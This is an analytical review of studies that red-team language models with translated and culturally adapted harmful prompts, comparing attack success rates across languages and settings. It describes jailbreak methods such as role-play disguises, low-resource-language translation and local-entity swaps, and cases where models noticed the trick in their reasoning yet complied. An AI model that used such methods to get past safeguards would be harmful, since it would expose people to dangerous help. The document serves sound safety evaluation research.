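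These are high rates for models that were among the most advanced of late 2025. Results were similar across the four categories of harm, with 33% to 42% of answers safe in each, averaged over models, languages and phrasings. Said and Sani conclude that Western-centred safety training overlooks African harms. They also write that prompts about local guns and coercion succeeded more often than generic requests about violence, but their dataset contains no such generic requests. The same models might have helped just as readily with American tax evasion or exam cheating.

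In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues put 400 prompts to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that mixes English with local languages. They adapted 172 of the prompts from English test sets by inserting Nigerian institutions, ethnic groups and materials, and wrote the other 228 themselves. Two native speakers per language scored each answer for harm, helpfulness and comprehension.

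Models refused up to 69% of the prompts in English, but refusal rates fell as low as zero in Yoruba, mainly because the models failed to understand the prompts. Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages, had the highest attack success rate (ASR) in English, 60%, but understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts. Even so, the ASR of most models was higher in the Nigerian languages than in English. GPT-4o Mini's rose by 23 percentage points in Yoruba. Models had the most trouble with prompts about cultural stereotypes and discrimination, which had an ASR of 44% in Pidgin.

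Because the English prompts already had a Nigerian setting, these comparisons measure only the effect of language. The effect of the setting would be easy to test too, since 172 of the prompts have a published English original. Running those originals through the same six models would show whether the Nigerian details made any difference.

### Does adaptation keep the request the same?

Even matched pairs can differ in more than their setting. Choi, Lim and Kim illustrate their method with a request for an article that insults Black people in New York. The Korean, Japanese and Thai versions instead insult people from one region of the country, and the Khmer version insults Vietnamese people. In three of the four versions, the alleged fault also changes from laziness to violence, rudeness or dishonesty.

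Regional insults can do harm, but many people would consider them less serious than racist ones. A developer's rules might also mention race but not home region. A model that wrote the regional insult would then be following its rules, as the policy explanation predicts. The judge could still count the answer as a failure, because the study's list of harms includes regional prejudice.

Adapted prompts can have a higher attack success rate (ASR) than translated ones simply because fewer of them are severe. Suppose a model answers 10% of severe requests and 40% of mild ones, whatever country they are set in. If 80% of the translated prompts are severe, their ASR is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%. If only half of the adapted prompts are severe, their ASR is 25%. This nine-point gap is about the average in the four-language study.

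Adapting a request does not always make it less severe. In Kim and colleagues' examples, a request about smuggling drugs across a border becomes one about contaminating drinking water in Busan, and a request for people's identity numbers and addresses becomes one for the genetic and medical records of patients at infertility clinics. The new requests seem at least as serious as the old ones, but they involve different harms, and a model might treat smuggling and poisoning differently whatever country the request is set in. The method keeps an act and a target in each request, but the act can change and the new target need not be equivalent.

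The results give only a faint hint about severity. The Khmer example still targets an ethnic group, and the success rate for prompts about bias and hate rose by 24.4 points in Khmer, more than in any other language. In Japanese, where the example has a regional target, it rose by only 5.6 points. If milder targets explained the gap, we would expect the opposite, but one example per language can't show what the other prompts look like.

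Native speakers could settle much of this by rating the severity of both prompts in each pair before seeing any answers. Researchers could then use only the pairs in which both prompts received similar ratings. They could also match prompts more closely, for example by pairing an insult to people from Kansai, a region of Japan, with an insult to people from an American region.

Adapted prompts also tend to contain more detail, which could affect refusal in any culture. Kim and colleagues tested this with general and detailed versions of 600 requests, in English with Western details and in Korean with Korean ones. For Llama, detail lowered the attack success rate from 16.7% to 8.6% in English but raised it from 32.4% to 43.8% in Korean. The researchers conclude that detail helps a model recognise a threat in a familiar setting, but helps the request succeed in an unfamiliar one because of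 gaps in the model's cultural knowledge.

But for plain requests, only Llama shows this reversal. Adding detail raised Gemma-2's attack success rate by 3.5 points in English and 10.3 in Korean, and EXAONE's by 8.3 points in English and 5.0 in Korean. Detail alone, without culture, could therefore explain EXAONE's whole rise in Korean. Kim and colleagues also calculate a larger "culture effect" by comparing detailed English prompts with detailed Korean ones, but that comparison changes the language as well as the setting.

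Adapted requests may also succeed more often because developers used the original English prompts, which come from public test sets, in safety training. A model that learned to refuse an original prompt might also refuse its translation, and any new rewriting would then succeed more often, whether or not it used local details. Llama's results count against this explanation, since new Western details made the model safer, but the results for Gemma-2 and EXAONE are compatible with it.

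### Does the judge treat both versions alike?

The four-language study counts an answer as unsafe only if it breaks the rules for the prompt's assigned category, and some translated prompts fitted their category badly. GPT-4.1 rated this fit from 0 to 5. In Japanese, the translated prompts scored 0.56 for toxic language and 1.43 for sexual content, while the adapted prompts scored 4.25 and 4.83. These two categories also had the largest Japanese rises in unsafe answers from translated to adapted prompts, at 14.1 and 20.0 points. A prompt that barely asks for sexual content will seldom produce any, so part of the rise may reflect poor translated prompts.

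Without those two categories, the average rise in Japanese falls from 7.9 to 6.1 points. Poor fit can't explain all of the rise, though. In Khmer, the ASR rose by 8.5 points even though the translated prompts fitted almost as well as the adapted ones (4.32 versus 4.80) and were nearly as plausible (4.49 versus 4.88 out of 5).

The judge's rules can change an ASR far more than adaptation does. Kim and colleagues scored the same Korean answers twice, once with their own rules for each category and once with the general rules of HarmBench, an English test set. For Llama's answers to plain misinformation requests, the ASR was 48.8% under their rules and 2.6% under HarmBench's. Scores under their rules matched the judgments of three Korean annotators 72% of the time on average, compared with 55% under HarmBench's, which is a reason to prefer their rules. But all 300 answers in this check came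 from adapted prompts, so it could not show whether the judge was stricter with adapted prompts than with translated ones.

Choi, Lim and Kim do not report any human check of the judge's safety verdicts. They also give no refusal rates, so the lower ASR on translated prompts may partly reflect confused or off-topic answers. Native speakers could address both problems by labelling a sample of answers from each version as unsafe, refused or off-topic, without knowing which kind of prompt produced them.

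Using two judges does not remove the uncertainty. In *KSAFE-MM*, the average ASR on the general set was 37.9% when either judge's verdict was enough and 19.2% when both had to agree. A judge equally strict with both versions usually wouldn't change which had the higher ASR, but it could change the size of the gap.

### Do small models speak for larger ones?

The four-language study tested no model larger than 12 billion parameters, and other studies disagree about whether larger models are safer. Ukarapol and colleagues found that larger models were generally safer in Thai, including within the same model family. In *KSAFE-MM*, the larger model had the higher ASR in all three families tested, by 0.3 to 5.5 points. Kim and colleagues found no consistent relationship between size and safety among models of 2 to 32 billion parameters.

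A safer model can still have a large gap between translated and adapted prompts, as Gemma did in the four-language study. The Khmer test in *CAGE* included Gemma models with 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. The larger one was safer on both kinds of prompt, but its average ASR still rose from 7.0% on translated prompts to 18.8% on adapted ones. That gap of about 12 points was only slightly smaller than the 14-point gap for the smaller model.

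The evidence on leading commercial models comes from the Thai and Hausa studies, which have no matched translations. The high rates Said and Sani found in English show that such models can fail on requests about Nigerian harms, but not that the Nigerian setting caused the failures. The matched text comparisons used only open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the average nine-point gap may not hold for the much larger systems that most people use.

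## Is it the language or the local setting that changes the answer?

A Korean prompt about a Korean bank differs from its American original in both language and setting. The *CAGE* comparisons keep the language Korean and change only the setting. To measure both effects, researchers also need less natural combinations, such as an English request about a Korean bank, which *ROK-FORTRESS* includes. In this test set from the American data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, switching from English to Korean lowered harm scores by about 10 points, and switching to Korean people, places and institutions lowered them by about 4. But when the researchers removed the tricks that disguised the harmful requests, the language effect nearly vanished on average, and in open models switching to Korean raised harm scores.

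### Four versions of one request

The test set contains 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety. They cover explosives and weapons of mass destruction (389 tasks), crime (382), political violence (370) and leaks of military or infrastructure information (94). Each task has a harmful request, a harmless request on a similar topic, and a checklist of one to seven yes-or-no questions about harmful content in the answer. Most of the harmful requests are disguised, for example as a story or a role for the model to play. Expert red-teamers wrote 496 of the tasks for this study, and the other 739 come from FORTRESS, an earlier English test set.

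Of these tasks, 565 mention no particular place, so each has only an English and a Korean version. The other 670 refer to American people, places or institutions and each have four versions: English with American details, Korean with American details, English with Korean details, and Korean with Korean details.

Native Korean speakers adapted the prompts by hand, without AI tools. They replaced each American reference with a Korean counterpart of similar role and scale, then translated the result back into English to check its meaning. Each task took 30 to 60 minutes. In one example, Groom Lake, an American military test site, becomes Korea's Anheung Test Site. The adaptation changes the local entities but not the scheme, so the two versions should be closer in severity than many of the pairs in *CAGE*.

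### How the two effects are calculated

The researchers measure how much harm an answer contains instead of just labelling it safe or unsafe. Korean policy experts weight each checklist item 1, 2 or 3 according to how dangerous it is. Three judge models fill in the checklist by majority vote. An answer's score is the total weight of the harmful items it contains, divided by the total weight of the checklist, and a refusal scores zero. If the items weigh 3, 2 and 1 and an answer contains the last two, it scores 3/6, or 0.5. A model's harm score, H, is its average score over all tasks, multiplied by 100.

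The researchers then define two differences:

Language effect = H(English) − H(Korean)

Context effect = ½ · {[H(English, US) − H(English, Korea)] + [H(Korean, US) − H(Korean, Korea)]}

The language effect uses only the tasks that mention no place. A positive number means that the Korean version drew less harm.

Suppose a model scores 40 in English with American details, 34 in English with Korean details, 30 in Korean with American details and 28 in Korean with Korean details. Korean details lower the score by 6 points in English and by 2 in Korean, so the context effect is 4.

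The paper is inconsistent about this second measure. It defines the context effect as an average over both languages, but its results section describes an English-only comparison, which would give 6 in the example. The paper's other figures show how much this matters, because they include how much smaller each model's language effect is when the details are Korean. That reduction always equals the context effect in English minus the context effect in Korean. In the example, the language effect is 10 points with American details and 6 with Korean ones, a difference of 4, and the context effect is 6 in English and 2 in Korean, also a difference of 4.

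Over the 14 models, this difference averages about 1.8 points. If the reported context effect of 4.5 points is an average over both languages, the effect is about 5.4 points in English and 3.5 in Korean. If it is the effect in English alone, the effect in Korean is about 2.6 points. Either way, Korean details lowered harm scores on average.

### Lower harm scores in Korean

The researchers tested five closed models, which companies offer only as a service, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested five large open models, such as DeepSeek V3.2, and four models from Korean companies. They found that local settings lowered harmful compliance, though they had expected these settings to raise it by getting around safety triggers built for Western contexts.

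On the tasks without a place, 12 of the 14 models had lower harm scores in Korean than in English. The largest drop was 28 points, for Mistral Large 3, a French open model. Adding Korean details lowered the scores of all 14 models in English and of 11 in Korean. LG's K-EXAONE had the largest context effect, 12 points, although a Korean model should find Korean institutions familiar. If unfamiliar names generally let requests through, at least some models should have scored higher in English with Korean details, but none did.

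For two models, K-EXAONE and Kanana 2 (from the Korean company Kakao), the effects of language and setting overlapped, so switching to Korean made 7 to 8 points less difference when the details were already Korean. Only these two overlaps remain in the full *ROK-FORTRESS* paper after a correction for running 14 tests, although an earlier abstract, from May 2026, described an overlap in "many models".

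The panel of judges was less reliable on translated Korean prompts, where its harm scores had a correlation of 0.75 with scores based on human labels, compared with 0.86 or more for the other versions. Scores based on human labels for 97 tasks were still lower in Korean for all five models checked, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

Korean details could also lower harm scores because models are trained on less text about Korea, but the differences between areas don't support this explanation. If it were right, the effect should be largest for leaks of military information, since a model trained on little text about Korean military bases has less to reveal. The context effect there was 3.3 points, the smallest of the four areas. Judges also count an apparent disclosure in this area even if the model made it up. For explosives and weapons of mass destruction, where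 much of the technical content is the same in every country, the effect was 5.1 points. The differences between areas are small enough to be chance.

### Removing the disguise

The researchers next tested whether the effects depended on the disguises. A language model cut each request to one or two casual sentences that kept the harmful aim, and people reviewed the shortened requests. The 14 models complied with an average of only 9.6% of these plain requests, and the average language effect shrank to 0.9 percentage points.

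That average combines opposite results. The closed models still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average. All five of the large open models complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points on average. Of the four models from Korean companies, two were safer in Korean (HyperCLOVA X by 15.0 points and Kanana 2 by 7.1), and the other two showed almost no difference.

The drop from 10 points to 0.9 is partly due to a change of measure. The main test measures how much harm an answer contains, while the plain-request test records only whether the model addressed the question, even with warnings attached. Refusal rates allow a fairer comparison. When the requests were disguised, closed models refused 61.2% of harmful requests in English and 65.9% in Korean, a gap of 4.7 points. Without the disguises the gap was 4.5 points, so closed models' extra caution in Korean hardly depended on them.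 Open models went from refusing 3.3 points more often in Korean to complying 6.0 points more often. This comparison is approximate because the refusal rates cover all the tasks, not only those without a place.

Other experiments with plain requests fit this pattern. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of 572 harmful prompts in English and 29.2% in Korean. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested ten languages and found that open models were safest in English, but English was one of the least safe languages for Anthropic's Sonnet.

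The effect of Korean details on compliance with plain requests would best separate language from setting. *ROK-FORTRESS* shows compliance for all four versions in a bar chart, but gives no figure for this effect in its text or appendices. The 4-point protection from Korean details is therefore established only for disguised requests, whereas the comparisons in *CAGE* that found adapted Korean prompts more successful used plain ones.

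### Weaker attacks or more caution?

The researchers offer two explanations for the lower scores. The first is that red-teamers had repeatedly refined the prompts against American models such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The prompts may depend on exact wording, pacing or cultural details that a translator cannot preserve, so changing the language or entities could weaken the attack even though the harmful aim stays the same.

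The reversal in open models supports this explanation, as does the way their harm scores fell on disguised requests. The average language effect in these models was 13.7 points, but their refusal rate rose by only about 3 points. In Korean, they mostly gave less harmful answers instead of refusing.

But if tuning is the cause, rewording a prompt in English while keeping its American details should also lower the harm score. The study doesn't include that comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 10-point or 4-point drop has to do with Korea.

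The second explanation is that models are more cautious in Korean generally, including with harmless requests. The harmless twins test this explanation. The table shows the percentage of requests that models refused.

| Version | Harmful, closed models | Harmless, closed models | Harmful, open models | Harmless, open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, American details or no place | 61.2 | 7.0 | 23.2 | 4.6 |
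| Korean, American details or no place | 65.9 | 11.3 | 26.5 | 5.9 |
| English, Korean details | 63.7 | 10.9 | 25.4 | 6.7 |
| Korean, Korean details | 68.2 | 14.7 | 29.2 | 7.9 |

In the first two rows, switching to Korean raised closed models' refusal rates by 4.7 points for harmful requests and 4.3 points for harmless ones. The increases were similar in the last two rows, at 4.5 and 3.8 points. This looks more like general caution about Korean text than better recognition of harm. In open models, refusals of harmless requests rose by little more than a point.

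The table is less informative about the effect of the local setting. The first two rows cover all 1,235 tasks and the last two cover only the 670 tied to a place, so a difference between the first and third rows could come from the tasks themselves. Still, closed models refused 7.0% of harmless requests in the first version and 14.7% in the last. The extra safety therefore comes with more refusals of harmless requests from ordinary Korean users asking about Korean matters.

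More refusals can't explain the whole drop in harm. When the researchers excluded refusals, the average language effect was still 9.9 points and the context effect 3.8. This check is imperfect because refusals may remove the most dangerous tasks from the Korean results and leave milder ones. But open models refused so few extra requests in Korean that this could explain only a small part of their drop in harm.

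Most likely, closed models are somewhat more cautious in Korean, while most of the drop in open models comes from the attacks themselves becoming weaker.

### What the models wrote before answering

Changing the language or setting reversed a model's decision in many individual cases that the averages don't show. The researchers collected 2,872 pairs in which the same model complied with one version of a request and refused the other. When the versions differed in language, models refused only the Korean one 711 times and only the English one 336 times. When they differed in setting, models refused only the one with Korean details 1,072 times and only the one with American details 751 times.

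Korean details can therefore make harmful requests less likely to succeed on average, even though hundreds of requests got through only with those details. Some of these reversals would have happened anyway, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Asking each question several times would show how many reversals were due to this variation.

Some of the models write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to check whether the reasoning or the answer showed awareness of the trick in the prompt. In roughly a third of the pairs of reasoning and answer, the model identified the trick in its reasoning but did not mention it in its answer. The researchers describe these as cases where the model spotted the attack and complied anyway.

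Such cases were more common when the model had refused the Korean version (36.8%) than when it had refused the English one (20.5%). The researchers suggest that awareness leads to refusal more reliably in Korean, which would fit the connection explanation. But noticing a role-play trick is different from recognising a harm specific to one country. The researchers also selected the pairs by their outcomes and describe the analysis as observational, so it can't show that awareness caused the refusals.

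Some evidence also supports the recognition explanation. When a request got through only with Korean details, the model showed no awareness of the trick in either its reasoning or its answer in 40.9% of pairs, compared with 30.0% when it refused only the Korean version.

Gemini classified the Korean entities as influencing the outcome in 88.5% of the pairs that differed in setting. This is weak evidence, because the researchers created those pairs by changing the entities.

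In individual cases, a Korean setting sometimes led to a refusal and sometimes to an answer. Claude Opus 4.5 gave detailed help with acquiring an illegal gun when the request was set in Dallas, but refused when it was set in Incheon, Korea, citing local law. Llama 4 Maverick refused a request about smuggling from Mexico to the United States but answered the same request about smuggling from China to Korea. Mistral Large 3 became cautious when the names of Korean criminals appeared in Korean script, but missed them in Latin letters. This last case fits the surface-cue explanation well, since only the script changed. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate patterns, so the examples don't show how common each pattern is.

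### Why *CAGE* found the opposite

Only part of the *ROK-FORTRESS* result conflicts with *CAGE*. *CAGE* compared two kinds of prompt that were both in Korean, so the 10-point language effect is not relevant to the comparison. The comparable test in *ROK-FORTRESS* changed American details to Korean ones in prompts written in Korean. With that change, 11 of 14 models became safer, by roughly 3 points on average, whereas all four models in *CAGE* became less safe.

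*ROK-FORTRESS* calls the two studies complementary, noting that *CAGE* covers broader types of harm, uses prompts written by a language model, and labels each answer only as safe or unsafe. We can check some of these differences with the *ROK-FORTRESS* data.

The scoring method probably does not explain the conflict between the two studies. Scores were still lower in Korean when the researchers counted an answer as unsafe if it contained any item on the checklist. The types of harm do not explain the conflict well either. Korean details lowered harm scores in all four areas, including by 4.1 points for crime, but in the four-language study, Korean requests about illegal activities succeeded far more often after adaptation. Neither study tested whether it matters who writes the prompts.

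How deeply a request is adapted seems to matter more. *ROK-FORTRESS* swaps entities, while *CAGE* rebuilds the whole request. When researchers swapped little more than entities, as in *CAGE*'s fixed templates, *KSAFE-MM*, and the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, the effect was mostly small and could go in either direction.

The two results may also differ because the studies started with different prompts. *ROK-FORTRESS* starts with attacks that red-teamers had refined in English, so almost any change could weaken them. *CAGE* starts with public English prompts that developers may have used in safety training, and almost any change to those could make them more successful. Both studies could therefore find a large effect even if Korean culture made no difference. Rewording the original prompts without changing the country they are set in would reveal either bias.

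The models also differ in size. Those Kim and colleagues used for the Korean comparison had fewer than 10 billion parameters, while most of those in *ROK-FORTRESS* are far larger. Both studies tested an LG model. EXAONE-3.5-7.8B became less safe with the adapted prompts in *CAGE*, while the 236-billion-parameter K-EXAONE became safer with Korean details in *ROK-FORTRESS*. The two models differ in size and generation and faced different prompts, so it is impossible to say which difference reversed the result.

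The results suggest that swapping names does little by itself, while rewriting the scheme around local practice lets more undisguised requests through, at least in small models. Researchers could test this by applying the four-version design to whole scenarios. They would write a *jeonse* fraud request and an American rental fraud request of similar severity, each in English and Korean, and give all four versions, undisguised, to small and large models. If the Korean scheme succeeded more often in both languages, the setting would be responsible, but if it did so only in Korean, the combination of setting and language would be.

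### What a change of language does by itself

The idea that translation weakens refusal comes largely from two studies of older models. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a widely used test set called MultiJail. It reports that, in a preliminary test, the share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% to 55% as the amount of text available in a language fell. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023) reports that GPT-4 helped with fewer than 1% of harmful requests in English but nearly half of them in Zulu or Scots Gaelic. The study's best-known figure, 79%, is the success rate when an attacker can combine several low-resource languages.

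These numbers no longer describe most leading models. *ROK-FORTRESS* reran the MultiJail prompts on 13 models and found unsafe rates of 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones. For seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, unsafe rates were very slightly lower in low-resource languages. The paper says the gap is within one point for all leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it lists a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro.

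Larger gaps remained in Llama-3.1-8B (17.4 points), EXAONE-3.5-7.8B (9.4) and Mistral Large 3 (8.8). Much of the evidence that cultural adaptation raises the attack success rate also comes from the first two. A general weakness in Korean does not explain a gap between two Korean prompts, but it is another reason not to assume that results from these two models carry over to larger ones.

Even for the same small model, the size of the gap depends on the test. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to none of 75 English prompts and to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3%) in five other languages. The paper presents the fall from GPT-4's 79% as consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. This comparison is weak because the figures come from different models and the 79% combines several languages.

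Commercial testing also suggests that models are safest in English. Welo Data, which sells data services to AI developers, reports this in *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), based on 210,000 pairs of models and prompts in dozens of languages. It also reports that translating a refused English prompt can often get it past a model's safeguards. But that finding alone can't establish that English is safer, because a fair comparison must also count the prompts that a model answers in English and refuses in another language.

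### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) count failures in both directions. They tested 61 configurations, each a model with particular settings, such as how random its output is. They gave each configuration the 315 MultiJail prompts in ten languages and recorded ten answers to each prompt in each language, for 1.9 million answers in total.

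To analyse the answers, they used item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the model is the student, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α · [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is 0.5. The researchers focus on four of the parameters:

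- θ is the model's overall safety.
- β is the difficulty of the prompt in English, where a more difficult prompt is one that models more often answer unsafely.
- γ is the difficulty that a language adds to every prompt.
- τ is the extra difficulty of one particular prompt in one particular language.

Of the other two, δ adjusts for a model being unusually safe or unsafe in a particular language, and α adjusts for how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, γ, τ and δ are all zero.

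Suppose α is 1, θ is 2, and β and δ are 0. The chance of a safe answer in English is then σ(2), or 88%. If Swahili adds a γ of 0.5, the chance falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If the prompt also has a τ of 1 in Swahili, the chance falls to σ(0.5), or 62%. An ordinary attack success rate would mix the effects of γ and τ.

The data alone can't be used to separate γ from τ, because making every prompt harder would produce the same results as making the language harder. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts whose difficulty changed least between languages and assumed their τ was close to zero. They also assumed most other τ values were small unless the data indicated otherwise.

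They found that 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English. These 22 represent fewer separate models, because several configurations can share one model. They include all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3% in every configuration, so English was less safe by a much smaller margin.

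The researchers checked whether Grok only seemed safer in other languages because it misunderstood the prompts. Misunderstanding accounted for 2.2% of the answers overall, and English stayed 6 to 9 points less safe than the low-resource languages. On a second test set, XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were again least safe in English, but this group had eight new GPT configurations and eight fewer from Grok.

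These results do not show a consistent difference between open and closed models. In this study, OpenAI's models were mostly safest in English and DeepSeek's were not. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, the closed models as a group complied less in Korean than in English, while DeepSeek complied more with plain Korean requests. The two studies used different model versions and prompts, so their results don't support a general rule that closed models are safer outside English.

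The prompt-specific part, τ, comes closest to measuring the effect of culture. After allowing for each language's general difficulty, 44% of the prompts outside the 40 reference prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, between 17% and 27% were harder. The largest values of τ were more common for physical harms such as theft and weapons than for abstract ones such as discrimination.

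Bad translation explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but it produced some of the extreme cases. In one, a request about starting a car without its key was translated as one about warming the car up. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated prompts and found notable problems or worse in 11% of them, even though MultiJail's creators had described the translations as native.

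The native speakers then looked at 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of τ. They found that 12 did not fit the local culture, for example because they used an American slur or referred to the FBI. Five of the 12 also came across as less threatening, less specific, or more formal or casual in the new language.

An American reference left in a translated prompt may therefore make a harmful request harder to refuse. This would be consistent with *ROK-FORTRESS*, where most models gave less harmful answers in Korean when Korean entities replaced the American ones. But Zhang and colleagues did not report a similar check of prompts with ordinary values of τ. MultiJail's prompts were translated from English, so foreign references might be just as common in the ones that models refused easily.

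## Must a model understand a culture to refuse harm in it?

A model does not need to understand a culture well to refuse most harmful requests set in it. In Choi and colleagues' *XL-SafetyBench*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected only 48% of the cultural problems hidden in everyday Indian requests, but it gave unsafe answers to 2% of the Indian attacks. Understanding the culture doesn't guarantee refusal either. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 89% of the Korean problems and still gave unsafe answers to 62% of the Korean attacks.

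If models failed mostly because they didn't recognize the harm, they should refuse more reliably in the cultures they know best. There is only weak evidence that they do, although few of the tests use harms that can be recognized only with local knowledge.

### Three measures

For each of ten countries, the test has 450 disguised attacks and 100 everyday requests with a hidden cultural problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judges the answers to both.

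Choi and colleagues measure the ASR and the neutral-safe rate, which is the share of answers that are irrelevant or incoherent. The remaining answers are proper refusals, so a model with an ASR of 20% and a neutral-safe rate of 50% refused only 30% of the attacks.

The third measure, the cultural sensitivity rate, uses the everyday requests. For example, a user might ask for help with a long list of arrangements for a party in South Korea, including printing the name tags in red ink, which is taboo there. The rate is the share of relevant answers that mention the problem, so a model that mentions it in 45 of 90 relevant answers scores 50%. The researchers also tried a short version of each problem, a question of one or two sentences in which the user is plainly about to make the mistake.

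### Results for ten leading models

The table shows each model's average over the ten countries, in per cent.

| Model | Attack success rate | Problems noticed in short questions | Problems noticed in long requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.8 | 90.4 | 68.2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.9 | 87.9 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.1 | 87.9 | 60.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6 | 83.9 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4 | 92.5 | 76.1 |
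| GPT-5.4 | 47.1 | 84.9 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 93.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.2 | 82.3 | 42.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0 | 58.8 | 11.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8 | 69.8 | 13.8 |

The average ASR was lowest for the United States, at 34.5%, and highest for the United Arab Emirates, at 57.0%. Gemini 3 Flash had the widest range, from 29.1% on American attacks to 80.0% on Emirati ones, while Grok ranged from 3.1% on American attacks to 48.2% on Spanish ones. GPT-5.4, however, had a lower ASR on German and Turkish attacks than on American ones.

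Comparisons between companies need some caution because Choi and colleagues kept only attacks that had worked on GPT-4.1, GPT-5 nano or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer OpenAI and Google models may share weaknesses with these models, which would raise their ASRs compared with Anthropic's. This can't explain the results for Llama and Mistral, which failed more than 90% of the time on attacks developed against other companies' models.

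Newer models have since replaced most of these ten. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well the latest models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Its single combined score can't show whether the gaps between countries have narrowed, so the country figures here describe only models from 2025 and early 2026.

### Do models that notice more also refuse more?

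Across all ten models, the correlation between the ASR and the cultural sensitivity rate is −0.74. (A correlation of −1 would mean that one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.) Models with higher cultural sensitivity therefore tended to be safer. But among the seven closed models the correlation was only −0.27, which is not statistically significant. Nearly all of the difference is due to Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which did badly on both measures, since the correlation among the other eight models is also about −0.27.

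With only seven models, the true correlation between awareness and safety could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.85 and 0.61, so this result doesn't show that the two are unrelated. The correlation across all ten models is stronger, but it doesn't show that awareness causes refusal, since a company that puts more work into safety training may also put more into cultural knowledge.

Comparing one model's results across countries avoids this problem because the model's training is the same. Gemini 3 Flash identified more of the Korean problems (88%) than the American ones (79%), yet its ASR was 74% in Korea and 29% in the United States. Averaged over the ten models, Korea had the second-highest awareness and also the second-highest ASR. Across the ten countries, average awareness and average ASR have a correlation of about −0.20, which changes to about 0.31 without the United States.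 However, the attacks differ by country, and the Korean ones may be harder to resist.

General ability in a language doesn't explain the pattern well either. Choi and colleagues gave the ten models 500 questions from Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, in each country's language. Models that scored higher in a language tended to have a lower ASR in it, with a correlation of −0.47. Most of that correlation came from some models being better overall and some languages being easier for all models. Once the researchers subtracted each model's and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03.

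Each country appears in only one language, so the ASR gap between the United States and the United Arab Emirates could come from Arabic, from the Emirati setting or from both. To separate the two effects, the researchers repeated the cultural awareness test in English for seven countries. The average hardly changed. Models showed slightly more awareness in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and slightly more in English for Türkiye, Korea, India and Japan. The researchers suggest that English helped in the latter group because much of the detailed commentary on non-European societies is in English. They did not repeat the attacks in English, so the cause of the ASR gap remains unclear.

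### Knowing a custom and acting on it

Models often fail to flag a problem in a longer task even when they can identify it in a short question. On average, the ten models flagged 83.2% of the problems in short questions but only 49.9% when the same problems were part of a longer task. All ten did worse on the longer tasks. Grok and GPT-5.4 flagged about 84% and 85% on the short questions, but Grok fell to 25% on the longer tasks and GPT-5.4 only to 64%.

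The long requests differ from the short ones in both length and main task, so it is hard to tell which difference matters more. A model may also detect a problem but leave it out of the answer as unnecessary for the user. The short questions are therefore a better measure of knowledge, and they support the same conclusion about safety. Scores on them correlate with the ASR at about −0.78 across the ten models and −0.21 across the seven closed ones.

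In *AdaCultureSafe*, Kang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared what models know about each custom with how respectfully they respond to requests about it. They collected 4,800 descriptions of customs in 22 countries from etiquette and travel guides. For each custom, Alibaba's model Qwen3-Max wrote five multiple-choice questions to test knowledge and five offensive requests. One request is for an argument that the Chinese should give up their concern with "face", or reputation, in favour of Western directness. Two judge models rated how respectful the answers to these requests were.

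The seven models tested answered 81% to 94% of the knowledge questions correctly, but their respect scores ranged from 51 to 85 out of 100. Within each model, knowing a custom had almost no correlation with being respectful about it (−0.05 to 0.03). When Kang and colleagues put false information about the customs into the prompts, knowledge scores fell sharply, while respect scores held steady or rose. The researchers conclude that the models rely on general caution instead of on what they know about a culture.

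The design of the test makes this result less surprising. The models knew most of the customs, so there was little variation in knowledge to correlate with anything else. More importantly, when a request names a custom and attacks it, the disrespect is clear from the request itself, and knowing more about "face" would not make it look ruder. Many people would also regard an argument against a custom as ordinary debate, so a low respect score does not necessarily mean the model failed to refuse harm.

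Kang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer answers that were respectful and used relevant cultural facts. The training examples covered only Chinese customs, but the respect score rose for all 22 countries, by 12.6 points for China and 12.0 on average. Knowledge scores barely changed, so the model became more respectful without learning much more about the cultures. It may have learned to draw on what it already knew about each country, as the researchers intended, or it may have picked up a general habit of defending customs.

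### Harms found in only one country

The recognition explanation also predicts that harms specific to one country will get through more often than harms found everywhere. Choi and colleagues can check this because half of their attacks involve types of harm shared by all ten countries and half involve local types. The average ASR was 44.2% for the shared types and 45.3% for the local ones.

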